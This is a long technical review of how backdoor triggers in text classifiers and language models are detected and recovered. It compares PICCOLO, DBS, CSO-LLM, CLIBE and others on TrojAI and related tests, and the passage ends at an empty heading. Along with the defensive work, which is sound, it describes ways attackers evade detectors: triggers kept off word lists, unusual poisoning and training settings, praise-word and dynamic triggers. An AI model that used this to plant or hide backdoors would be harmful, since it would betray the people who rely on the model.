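The word "immensity" also shows that a search can miss a trigger when it treats tokens separately. BERT's tokenizer splits the word into "im", "men" and "sity", and nothing in the search required the three pieces to form a word. When Liu and colleagues ran GBDA on the model with this trigger, it found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on 70% of examples, whereas the real trigger worked on all of them. They then tried combinations of the ten most likely tokens for each position and found nothing better.

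Their own method, PICCOLO, assigns weights to whole words from a list of 7,000 common ones. A table converts each word into its tokens, so raising the weight of "immensity" raises "im" in the first position, "men" in the second and "sity" in the third at the same time. With this change, the search recovered the planted word. On a larger set of sentiment models, PICCOLO classified 90.7% correctly, but only 81.9% when Liu and colleagues made it search by token instead.

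PICCOLO searches for two words at once instead of trying to rebuild a long phrase. It takes the 10 or 20 most likely candidates for each word and tests them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair changes the label of more than 90% of the examples, the method reports a backdoor.

If none does, PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the candidate words. It trains a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether a sentence contains that word. It then compares the activations that indicate the word with those that most influence the suspected target label. A close match suggests that the model uses the word's presence to choose the label, even if the word alone isn't enough to change it.

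One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger that ended in "belief". No single word or pair of words from the phrase worked reliably. A combination of three did, but one of the three ranked only 330th among the candidates, and testing every combination that far down the list would take a great deal of computation. However, "belief" scored 193 on the sensitivity check, above the cut-off of 170. The most likely candidate in a clean model scored 119. Without this check, PICCOLO's accuracy on the sentiment models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

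An attacker could try to evade PICCOLO by making triggers from words that are not on its word list. When Liu and colleagues tested this, PICCOLO caught only 58% of the backdoored models. Doubling the list to 14,000 words, which then included the triggers, raised this to 83%. Their computer ran out of memory with lists longer than 21,000 words.

### Detection results and recovered triggers

The table gives the original detection accuracy of these methods on TrojAI's test models, in percent. Shen and colleagues ran UAT and DBS, and Liu and colleagues ran GBDA and PICCOLO. About half the models had backdoors, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

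| Task | UAT | GBDA | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 85.4 | 69.8 | 95.4 | 90.7 |
| Recognising names | 89.7 | – | 91.6 | 85.4–92.7 |
| Question answering | 78.3 | – | 90.5 | – |

These figures are dated. They come from 2022 and from models such as BERT and GPT-2. The defenders also had resources that a buyer of a single model may not have. Shen and colleagues used a quarter of the competition's training models to set their detection threshold. For the sentiment task, they also used a clean model to make sure the words they found were neutral. In a later TrojAI round, Yan and colleagues found that PICCOLO caught 81% of backdoored sentiment models and passed 96% of clean ones, while DBS caught 69% and passed 83%.

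High detection accuracy is weak evidence that a method found the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues show one case in which DBS recovered it, but they don't report how often this happened. DBS also classified 95% of models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure, and all of them when it was a pattern of replacing words with synonyms. Neither trigger is a fixed string, so DBS must have found some other string that set off the same backdoor. According to Liu and colleagues, this can happen because rewriting sentences into an unusual structure makes phrases such as "when you" much more common in the poisoned data, and the model learns to respond to those phrases.

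Such substitutes can still be useful, because a defender may not need the exact phrase to repair a model. Shen and colleagues took 60 backdoored models and trained them further on correctly labeled examples that contained the strings DBS had found. The planted triggers had worked more than 95% of the time on average in each task before this training, and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

PICCOLO has better evidence of recovery, but only for individual words. It ranked at least one planted word among its 20 most likely candidates in 21 of 24 backdoored sentiment models, compared with six for GBDA. A defender with PICCOLO's list would still have to work out which words belong together and in what order.

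Finding the exact trigger was harder still in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where models wrote free text. Maloyan and colleagues report that the best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, although strings that produced the attacker's output were much easier to find. Li and colleagues argue that no earlier inversion method had been shown to recover planted triggers. That is wrong about PICCOLO if single words count, but it holds for whole phrases. In their 2026 comparison, UAT, GBDA, DBS and PICCOLO recovered few of the tokens in "Tell me seriously".

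## Telling a planted trigger from words that naturally suggest the label

A search that scores words by how far they push a film-review classifier towards "positive" will mostly find words of praise, because the model learned to respond to praise. Li and colleagues poisoned a classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously" and used it to show how thoroughly words of praise can hide a trigger.

### What a search by margin finds

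They added each of the model's roughly 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and calculated

$$M(z) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[p(\text{true label} \mid x, z) - p(\text{target label} \mid x, z)\big]$$

where $z$ is the candidate trigger. This is the average margin with its sign reversed, so a lower score means a stronger push towards the target. It runs from 1, when the model is certain of the true label, to −1, when it is certain of the target.

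The best token was "Effective", with a score of 0.241, followed by "eficient" (Romanian for "efficient"), "adept" and "Handy". The word "seriously" came 830th, with a score of 0.798. With two labels, these scores mean that the model assigned negative reviews an average probability of 10% of being positive when "seriously" was added, compared with 38% for "Effective".

The full phrase, "Tell me seriously", scored −0.988, a probability of 99.4%, but many strings that nobody planted scored even better. "Rolls deeply eficient" came first with −0.999, and the real trigger came 1,892nd, presumably among the strings the search tried, since nobody could score all 27 trillion. In the clean version of the classifier, the twentieth-best string scored −0.994, so ordinary words had a stronger effect on the clean model than the real trigger had on the poisoned one.

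The margin is also a poor guide to the target label. In the poisoned model, "bland" pushed positive reviews towards "negative" more strongly than "Effective" pushed negative reviews towards "positive". A defender who relied on the strongest single token would wrongly suspect "negative" as the target label.

The idea that a backdoor produces an unusually large margin comes from work on images. *MM-BD* (2022) found that the largest margin a search could reach clearly separated backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. But in text, ordinary words can produce margins just as large.

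### Why a blacklist is not enough

One remedy, explicit blacklisting, is to remove words of praise before the search begins. Li and colleagues argue that this is safe because an attacker wouldn't choose "magnificent" as a trigger. The word would look out of place in an angry review, and a simple filter could catch it.

The list is hard to make. Flan-T5's vocabulary includes French, German and Romanian words, so a list of English praise would miss "hervorragend" (German for "excellent"), which appears in several of the highest-scoring strings. A classifier that sorts questions by topic would need a different list for every topic.

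Using the suspect model to make the list could remove the trigger too, because the backdoor makes the trigger look positive. The defender would run the model on each token alone and remove those it classifies as positive with high confidence. The poisoned model gives "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive, which ranks it 521st among the tokens. Any cut-off that keeps "seriously" therefore removes at most 520 tokens, leaving at least 309 of the 829 tokens that have a larger margin.

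A model without the backdoor would produce a better list of tokens to exclude. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group at Penn State University, used Flan-T5 before fine-tuning. Excluding tokens with a positive probability above 85% removed 1,789, while a threshold of 65% removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. The researchers chose 80%, which removed 3,088 tokens but left in positive foreign words such as "sănătos" (Romanian for "healthy"). This approach also requires a base model that the defender can trust.

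### Separating natural features from the backdoor

Researchers had already found the same problem in image classifiers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos when they contained a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak. A search for small, powerful patches would mistake this for a backdoor.

EX-RAY checks a trigger after another method has found it. For example, a patch might make a model label hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY identifies the neurons that distinguish hummingbirds from juncos, then those that distinguish hummingbirds with the patch from hummingbirds without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably works by looking like a junco. This check removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

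Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, separated the features before searching. They looked for a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each internal activation, that minimises

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\ell(y, g(m\,a(x))) - \ell(y, g((1-m)\,a(x)))\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ stands for the activations for a clean image, $g$ is the rest of the model, and $\ell$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. The best mask keeps the activations the model needs to recognise clean images, and the remaining ones don't help with this. Xu and colleagues then trained a second network to alter images to change the remaining activations as much as possible without changing the ones the mask keeps.

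With the mask, the method found the right target label in at least 98% of trials for each of six attacks, compared with between 22% and 68% without it. However, the method always outputs a target label, even for a clean model. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis added a threshold so that it could also classify a model as clean. With the more sensitive of the two thresholds they tried, it still flagged every clean model as backdoored on two of their three datasets.

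Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) adds a penalty to an existing search to discourage it from using natural features. The target label can get a high score from its natural features or from the backdoor, but other labels have only natural features, so they should lose most of their score when the search can't use them.

The argument is exact for a linear classifier whose score for label $k$ is $w_k \cdot y$, where $y$ represents the input and $w_k$ is a weighted sum of that label's training examples. Suppose the search may only use inputs of length 1 that are perpendicular to all the label's clean examples. Then $w_k \cdot y = 0$ for every label without a backdoor. For the target label, $w_k$ also includes some of the poisoned examples, so the best possible score is $|b_\perp|$, where $b_\perp$ is the part of their weighted sum that is perpendicular to the clean examples.

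In practice, CSO discourages natural features without excluding them completely, because a neural network isn't linear and a defender has only a few clean examples. On small photographs in ten classes, adding CSO to MM-BD still raised detection of one patch trigger from 66% to 96%, and the share of clean models that passed from 86% to 96%. But detection reached only 20% with a trigger that slightly warps the image.

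### A penalty for moving towards the target label

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues adapted this penalty to text. They gave the model the instruction and the candidate trigger but no review, and compared the resulting activations with those for real examples of the target label. The penalty increased with the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

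This is implicit blacklisting, because words that resemble the target label score worse but none are forbidden. Together with the explicit blacklist, it put "seriously" among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models. For the two models with reported rankings of three-token strings, "Tell me seriously" came first in one and second in the other.

Judging a phrase without a review still seems risky, given how positive "seriously" looks to the poisoned model when it stands alone. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues instead measured how the phrase changes the model's activations for a review:

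$$C(z) = \text{average over } x, x' \text{ of } \cos\big(\phi(x+z) - \phi(x),\ \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ gives the activations at the last token in a chosen layer, $x$ is an example without the target label, and $x'$ is an example with it. The first difference is the change the candidate causes, and the second is the change that would turn the model's representation of a negative review into that of a positive one.

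Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a negative review at (4, 1) and a positive one at (4, 5). The direction from negative to positive is straight up. If "magnificent" moves the negative review by (0.5, 2), the cosine between that movement and the upward direction is 0.97, and the word gets a large penalty. If the trigger moves it by (3, −0.5), the cosine is −0.16, and the trigger gets a small bonus. The model can still label the review positive, because later layers may have learned to respond to the sideways movement.

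Li and colleagues also tried a version, ALT, that compares the change with $\phi(x')$ itself. In the same example, the trigger's cosine with (4, 5) is 0.49, so ALT would penalise it for moving in a direction that positive and negative reviews share. On a larger model, ALT detected only three of ten backdoors in a setting where the main version detected all ten.

The search minimises the two scores together:

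$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda C(z)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and the words of praise fell far down the list:

| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

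Some of the published ranks must be wrong, or come from scores other than the ones shown. "MUST" should rank above "infectious" because its $J$ is lower (11.1 versus 12.3). This doesn't affect the main result, since "seriously" has a $J$ of only 5.8.

The penalty also does more than remove praise. $M$ can vary by at most 2, so at this weight a difference of 0.04 in $C$ outweighs any difference in $M$. For "seriously" to come second, nearly every other token must have a $C$ of about 0.1 or more, including words unrelated to sentiment. This is plausible because both differences in the formula subtract the same $\phi(x)$, which tends to make their cosine positive. "Seriously" ranks high mainly because it moves the activations in an unusual direction, which has little to do with its effect on the label.

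### Building the phrase one token at a time

Li and colleagues call their search greedy accretion. For each suspected target label, it works as follows:

1. Score every token by $J$ and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of these strings, try the different orders, and keep the best 20 results.
3. Continue with longer strings until an extra token improves the best score by less than 5%.
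4. Go back to the previous length and take the five best strings.

The top string is the recovered trigger. The search doesn't require the phrase's length in advance, but its stopping rule, as printed, divides the improvement by the new score. Once $J$ falls below zero, even a large improvement therefore comes out negative and stops the search. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, a follow-up by the same group, avoids this problem by dividing by the score's absolute value.

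For the Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues searched only the roughly 58,000 English tokens, because foreign tokens would stand out in an English task. Their running-time formula implies that finding a three-token phrase requires testing about 5.9 million strings per label, compared with 195 trillion possible phrases of that length.

The saving depends on at least one word of the trigger being among the first 20. "Seriously" has an unusual effect on the model even without "Tell me". A backdoor that responded only to its complete phrase would probably defeat this search, just as it can defeat UAT and GCG.

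A second version of the search works with embeddings. It starts with one zero vector, adjusts it by gradient descent to lower $J$, and then adds more vectors in the same way. This is much faster because it doesn't have to test the whole vocabulary, but it can't recover the phrase.

### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

Both versions use the penalty only to guide the search, not to make the final decision. The discrete version, which searches real tokens, averages the margins of the five best strings for each label. The continuous version has one margin per label. The label with the largest margin is the suspected target.

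Li and colleagues' fixed threshold for models with fewer than five labels is a margin of 0.9. With more labels, they use an order-statistic test, which asks how likely it is that the largest of several ordinary margins would be this large. They fit a probability distribution to the other labels' margins and calculate

$$p = 1 - G(\mu)^{K-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest margin, $K$ is the number of labels, and $G(\mu)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $\mu$. They report a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05.

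Suppose there are seven labels and 1% of the fitted distribution lies above the largest margin. Then $p = 1 - 0.99^6$, or 5.9%, and the model passes. If only 0.5% lies above it, $p$ is 3.0% and the model fails. The decision depends on the extreme end of a distribution fitted to just six numbers, so the test is less precise than the formula suggests.

### Choosing the settings by planting another backdoor

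The method needs a value for $\lambda$ and a layer where the penalty is measured. Li and colleagues make their own models from copies of the suspect model, so that they don't have to rely on models already known to be clean or poisoned. They call this procedure red-teaming.

They fine-tune ten copies on random subsets of the defender's clean examples, then make ten poisoned copies by planting a backdoor with the meaningless trigger "nb cf" and a random target label. Because they know this trigger, they can measure its cosine similarities in every layer and pick the layer where it points most clearly away from the target label. To choose $\lambda$, they run the continuous search on all 20 copies with several values and keep the one at which the search finds the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the other copies.

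If the original model already has a backdoor, light fine-tuning on a few clean examples may not remove it, so the "clean" copies could still be poisoned. The procedure would then count finding the old backdoor as a false alarm, and might reject the best setting. "Nb cf" is also a much odder trigger than "Tell me seriously", so the best settings for one may not suit the other.

Red-teaming also left the threshold of 0.9 unexplained. Li and colleagues justify it with a plot in which ten clean and ten poisoned models separate clearly, but a real defender wouldn't know which models were poisoned. The follow-up also chooses the threshold by red-teaming.

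### Detection and recovery results

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B to label film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative, and to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into seven topics. They planted either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb" as the trigger, using dirty-label or clean-label poisoning. There were ten poisoned models for each combination, and ten clean models for each model type and dataset.

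The table adds up the results from all these tests, counting only detections that identified the right target. CLIBE is a detector that perturbs a model's internal layers. "Margin only" is the discrete search without the penalty.

| Method | Backdoors detected, SST-2 (of 280) | Backdoors detected, Yahoo (of 200) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 259 | 189 | 5 |
| CSO, continuous | 239 | 173 | 10 |
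| PICCOLO | 195 | 44 | 8 |
| DBS | 114 | 50 | 54 |
| CLIBE | 51 | 15 | 56 |
| Margin only | 14 | 0 | 76 |

The comparison with "margin only" is the most informative because the two searches differ only in the penalty. Without the penalty, the search flagged almost every clean model and rarely identified the right target in a poisoned one. PICCOLO was the closest competitor on SST-2 but missed most backdoors on Yahoo.

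The discrete search also recovered most of the planted phrase. The next table shows how many of the 30 trigger tokens (three in each of ten models) each method found in the poisoned Qwen3-4B models on Yahoo.

| Method | Clean-label poisoning | Dirty-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 25 | 30 |
| ALT | 12 | 10 |
| Margin only | 5 | 8 |
| UAT | 8 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 2 | 1 |
| DBS | 0 | 1 |
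| GBDA | 0 | 0 |

Across all models and datasets, the discrete search recovered between 22 and 30 tokens of the phrase. A score of 30 means that it found all three words in every model. A score of 25 could mean five to eight complete phrases, and the measure doesn't check word order. The search also found "mb" in at least eight of every ten models. For Qwen3-4B, searching by margin alone found "mb" every time, so the penalty matters more for a trigger made of ordinary words.

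On one Nvidia A100, checking a Qwen3-0.6B sentiment model took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) with the discrete search and 20 minutes with the continuous search. DBS took 8 minutes, CLIBE 15, PICCOLO 60 and UAT 75. The discrete search's running time grows in proportion to the number of labels, so checking a model with seven topic labels would take over three days. Red-teaming is also slow. If each continuous search takes 20 minutes, trying one value of $\lambda$ on 20 copies takes nearly seven hours.

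The follow-up provides some further evidence that the penalty works. In it, models learned to write short summaries on request but much longer ones when the trigger was present, and the search used response length instead of the margin. Searching by length alone flagged 66 of 80 clean models, because words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" lengthen any model's summaries. With the penalty, the search flagged 13. In one poisoned model, the penalty moved "seriously" from 150th place to seventh, still behind odd tokens such as "Csv" and "updatedAt".

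### Weaknesses in the tests

Ten clean models per setting are too few to measure false alarms accurately. Even if none of the ten is flagged, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Pooling the settings helps, but the ten models in each setting differ only in which part of the training data they saw. By comparison, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned.

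Two triggers are also too few, and both suit a search that starts with single tokens. "Mb" is one token, and "seriously" is easy to pick out without the rest of its phrase. The results don't show how well the method would work on a longer trigger, or on one whose words have no effect separately.

Li and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and had to adapt them to newer models. For example, they cut PICCOLO's trigger length from seven to three and reduced the size of CLIBE's perturbations because the original value didn't work on Qwen3. DBS flagged 54 of 80 clean models in their tests, although Shen and colleagues had reported good results for it on more than 1,600 models. The older methods may work badly on these newer models, but someone who knew the methods better might have found better settings.

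There also seems to be a copying error in the recovery results. For Qwen3-4B, the discrete-search, ALT and margin-only figures are identical on SST-2 and Yahoo. The ALT and margin-only figures appear a third time for Flan-T5-small on Yahoo. The 25 and 30 tokens recovered from Qwen3-4B may therefore be correct for only one of the datasets. The discrete search gives similar results on the other models, so the overall finding probably still holds.

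*CSO-LLM* (Li and colleagues, 2025) overstates the case in saying that earlier work on text ignored the problem of words that naturally suggest the label. Shen and colleagues checked that DBS's words were neutral, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that Shen's team mentions the problem in an appendix.

### A trigger made of praise

The penalty relies on the attacker avoiding words that suggest the target label. Li and colleagues tested triggers that do suggest it, poisoning ten Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models with "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent". Both triggers worked every time, and average clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

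When the trigger was "magnificent", the discrete search detected all ten backdoors and the continuous search detected eight. Neither detected any of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The results for "magnificent" fit earlier work on images, in which Yang, Miller and Kesidis used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog" and still detected at least 90% of the backdoors. But the method's success with "magnificent" is fragile, since adding one more word of praise reduced detection to zero. Li and colleagues don't explain why the second word has this effect.

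They reply that "fabulous magnificent" is a poor trigger anyway, partly because similar words also activate the backdoor. They tried 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", on these models. The median word turned 42% of negative reviews positive, and the strongest turned 73%. In models poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the figures were 13% and 34%. A user might notice that the classifier overreacts to praise.

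This is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants sole control of the backdoor, but some attackers may not mind. In the follow-up, the same group treated leakage as a strength. They used "Briefly" as the trigger for overly long summaries and found that similar words such as "succinctly" also set off the backdoor, so honest users would trigger it by accident and pay for the extra text. The penalised search recovered between 14 and 19 of the 20 trigger tokens in this test. But that doesn't solve the problem with "fabulous magnificent", because "briefly" suggests the opposite of a long summary and so avoids the penalty.

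Their other reply is that a filter can remove the trigger when someone uses it. ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable, found both "fabulous" and "magnificent" in the poisoned reviews, but lowered clean accuracy by 4%. ONION also catches "mb", a trigger that Li and colleagues count as a fair test of their own method. And a filter protects only a defender who runs it on every input, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept the model.

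A trigger that suggests the target label but reads naturally would be a more serious challenge. In the Yahoo tests, the target was "politics", and an attacker could have used a passing reference to an election as the trigger. Such a phrase would fit into many questions without ONION flagging it, and the penalty might push it down the list along with the genuine political words. Li and colleagues tested praise only on the sentiment task, so nobody knows how often their search would miss a trigger like this.

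## False alarms and missed backdoors in classifiers

A trigger search always returns a best candidate string, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A defender who trusts that string too readily will reject clean models, and one who clears a model because the search result is weak will accept some backdoored ones.

### Triggers that nobody planted

For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues downloaded 56 ordinary models and searched them for triggers. Forty of the models classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed computer programs. They found 315 triggers, including at least one in every model, and called them natural backdoors. Three popular scanners, which look for small patches in images, found at most 65.

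Tao and colleagues used PICCOLO and DBS on the 14 text models and found, for each one, a string of ten words or fewer that changed the label more than 80% of the time. In one sentiment model, the single word "tomatoes" changed the label of about 90% of positive reviews to negative. Another string, "compelling refreshing refreshing", changed the label of negative reviews to positive.

The second string is a familiar case of praise pushing a model towards "positive". "Tomatoes" is harder to dismiss, because the word has nothing to do with whether a film is good. By Eisenstein's test, its link with the negative label is spurious, as a planted trigger's link would be. A penalty on words that resemble the target label might therefore leave "tomatoes" near the top of the list.

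Tao and colleagues didn't train the models themselves and assumed that nobody had poisoned them. Their main evidence about the cause comes from images. They designed triggers to work on three classifiers and tested them on five others, which had different architectures but the same training photographs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. This suggests that the models had learned the same accidental patterns from the same data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that biased training data contributes to natural backdoors in models that read program code, while the training settings make little difference.

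### What separates natural triggers from planted ones

Tao and colleagues say an accurate model has a backdoor if some fixed change to its inputs forces a chosen label without changing how a person would label those inputs. The definition applies equally to natural and planted backdoors. That makes sense for someone worried about misuse, since an attacker who discovers "tomatoes" can exploit it without poisoning anything. It is less helpful for deciding whether to reject a supplier's model, because all 14 text models would fail.

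Chen and colleagues compared how planted and natural triggers behave. They planted backdoors in models that check code for defects, using triggers such as "testo_init", and these triggers worked almost every time. The natural triggers they found in clean models worked between 3% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the label. In one model, CodeBERT, code with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code. Natural triggers may therefore work through features that ordinary inputs also use.

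The comparison isn't quite fair, though. CodeBERT's natural triggers worked only 18% of the time for one label and 57% for the other, and an unreliable trigger would probably change the model's activations less. Some of these triggers are also natural only in a loose sense. One, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", hid a defect when it replaced a variable's name. Chen and colleagues attribute such triggers to patterns in the training data, but "Choice" never occurs in the defect dataset and "Token" occurs in only two examples. The search may have found an odd string that confuses the model.

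EX-RAY tests the difference more directly, by comparing the features a trigger uses with those that normally separate two classes. EX-RAY also shows why choosing a better size limit can't solve the problem. In the TrojAI round that Liu and colleagues studied, the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A scanner must allow patches of 3,200 pixels to find the largest triggers, but at that limit the scanner they used flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

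*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, concludes that natural backdoors blur the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one. Planted triggers tend to be stronger than natural ones and to rely on features that have little to do with the target label. But the natural trigger "tomatoes" has both properties, so they don't prove that somebody planted a trigger.

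### How the attacker's training settings affect detection

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because a defender never learns about the backdoors that went undetected. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves and count how many are missed, but the result depends on how they plant them.

Yan and colleagues varied how intensely a model trains on poisoned data. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on posts labelled as hate speech or not (HSOL). The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. The table shows their three training regimes. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

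| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the backdoor works 70% of the time | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the backdoor works 70% of the time | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |

All the models had a clean accuracy of 91% to 95%, so an attacker gives up little by choosing an unusual regime.

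Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO, DBS and a third detector, Meta Classifier, which examines a model's weights instead of looking for a trigger. The defender makes 100 models, half of them poisoned, and trains a simple classifier to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones using summary statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and maximum. On the TrojAI models that Yan and colleagues had used to check PICCOLO and DBS, Meta Classifier caught 69% of backdoored models, the same share as DBS, and flagged none of the clean ones.

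With two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, there were 18 comparisons. Aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them, and so did conservative training. The detectors had different weaknesses:

- PICCOLO suffered more from conservative training, which leaves a high loss even at the planted trigger. On SST-2, it caught almost no backdoors even after moderate training.
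- DBS suffered more from aggressive training, which removes most of the gradient that would lead a search to the trigger.
- Meta Classifier also suffered more from aggressive training, because the weights end up far from those of the models it learned from. On HSOL, its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The count of 12 may understate the problem, since PICCOLO's results on SST-2 could hardly get worse. But in this experiment, Yan and colleagues report detection rates only for the backdoored models. A lower threshold might have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

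Yan and colleagues' unusual training settings are only just outside the ranges chosen for the TrojAI language models, which were learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers choose settings that plant a strong backdoor quickly, whereas an attacker has to train the model only once and may accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. A high benchmark score is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who is trying to hide. Other researchers have designed attacks to defeat trigger inversion, and theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect.

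### Triggers with no fixed words

Some backdoors are difficult to recover because the trigger isn't a string at all. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, call these dynamic backdoors, because the words that activate them change from one input to the next. They studied three kinds:

- With a style trigger, the attacker uses a language model to rewrite each text in a chosen style, such as poetry or song lyrics.
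- With a syntactic trigger, the attacker paraphrases each text into a rare sentence structure.
- With a perplexity trigger, the attacker has a language model continue each text and adds the continuation. The model learns to recognise machine-written text by how predictable its words are.

Trigger inversion tests inputs of the form $x \oplus t$, with the same string $t$ added to every example. With a dynamic trigger, the attacker's input is $g(x)$, where $g$ rewrites or extends the whole text. Generally, no single $t$ has the same effect as $g$, so a search can at best find a fragment that $g$ produces often, such as the "when you" that appears in many paraphrased sentences.

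Researchers disagree about how useful such fragments are to a defender. Shen and colleagues had good results with DBS on syntactic triggers, but Zeng and colleagues reply that success depends on which clean examples the defender uses. They calculate that if the examples are chosen at random, there is less than a 5% chance that a fixed string will work on 80% of them.

Zeng and colleagues' test results are more mixed than that calculation suggests. DBS detected every RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 with a perplexity or style trigger, but none of the toxic-comment detectors with a style or syntactic trigger. Searching for words can evidently expose a dynamic backdoor in some models, but a defender can't know in advance which ones.

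### Changing the weights instead of the input

CLIBE avoids the problem by changing the model instead of the input. Zeng and colleagues reason that a backdoor creates a route to the target label that ordinary inputs don't use. A small change to the weights should open this route to almost any input. A clean model has no such route, so a small change that relabels a few examples shouldn't have the same effect on others.

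For a model that labels comments toxic or harmless, the method works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary passages from a source such as Wikipedia, and keep up to 500 for each label that the model classifies with high confidence.
2. Take up to 80 of the "toxic" passages and adjust the weights in one attention layer, which combines information from different words, until the model calls these passages harmless. Limit how far the weights can move.
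3. Run the altered model on the remaining toxic passages. For each one, subtract the highest score of any other label from the score for "harmless".
4. Measure how tightly these differences cluster.
5. Repeat the process for every other pair of labels, and report a backdoor if the tightest cluster is below a fixed threshold.

The measure of clustering is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

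where $q_i$ is the share of the differences that fall into the $i$-th of a series of intervals, each 0.5 wide. In one example, a backdoored toxicity model had an entropy of 1.11, which is about what an even spread over three intervals would give. A clean model had an entropy of 2.89, equivalent to an even spread over 18. The threshold is 2.0. Zeng and colleagues chose entropy over the average difference because an attacker could lower the average by training the model to be less confident when it sees the trigger.

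The method was tested on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on four datasets. For each kind of trigger, the table shows the percentage of 320 backdoored models each detector caught.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 97 | 68 | 38 |
| Style | 95 | 25 | 13 |
| Syntactic | 89 | 20 | 29 |

CLIBE flagged about 3% of clean models. The comparison favours the other two detectors, since Zeng and colleagues gave each of them the threshold that worked best on the test models, provided that it flagged no more than 10% of clean ones. (PICCOLO's 29% may still be too high, because one of the eight detection rates behind it doesn't agree with the other scores reported for the same models.)

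CLIBE has more trouble with backdoors that work only on inputs from one of the non-target labels. On news classifiers with such a backdoor, it detected 96% of those with style triggers, 75% with perplexity triggers and 58% with syntactic triggers. The poisoning rate was high, at 10%. At a 1% poisoning rate, CLIBE detected 80% of toxicity models with a perplexity trigger, but the trigger worked only 85% of the time.

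CLIBE doesn't recover the trigger's words, so a model's owner can use it to reject the model but not to filter the trigger out of incoming text. It can still add to an ordinary search for trigger words, such as PICCOLO, which caught 70% of models backdoored with a long phrase. Adding the words PICCOLO found to the passages before CLIBE changed the weights raised this to 80%, even though those words often included only part of the phrase or none of it. CLIBE did badly on the triggers "Tell me seriously" and "mb" in Li and colleagues' later tests, but Zeng and colleagues hadn't designed it mainly for fixed triggers.

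CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular models from Hugging Face. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just below the threshold, and rarely made mistakes on texts with perplexity, style or syntactic triggers, so they were probably false alarms. The third was a toxicity detector with an entropy of 1.1 and more than 190,000 downloads in a month. It misclassified 96% of the test texts with perplexity triggers.

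Zeng and colleagues suspect that someone planted a backdoor in this model, but a natural weakness could look the same. A perplexity trigger adds several fluent sentences to a toxic comment, and a poorly trained detector might overlook an insult in a longer text. Comparing the model with another detector trained on the same data would help settle the question.

### Letting a language model write the trigger

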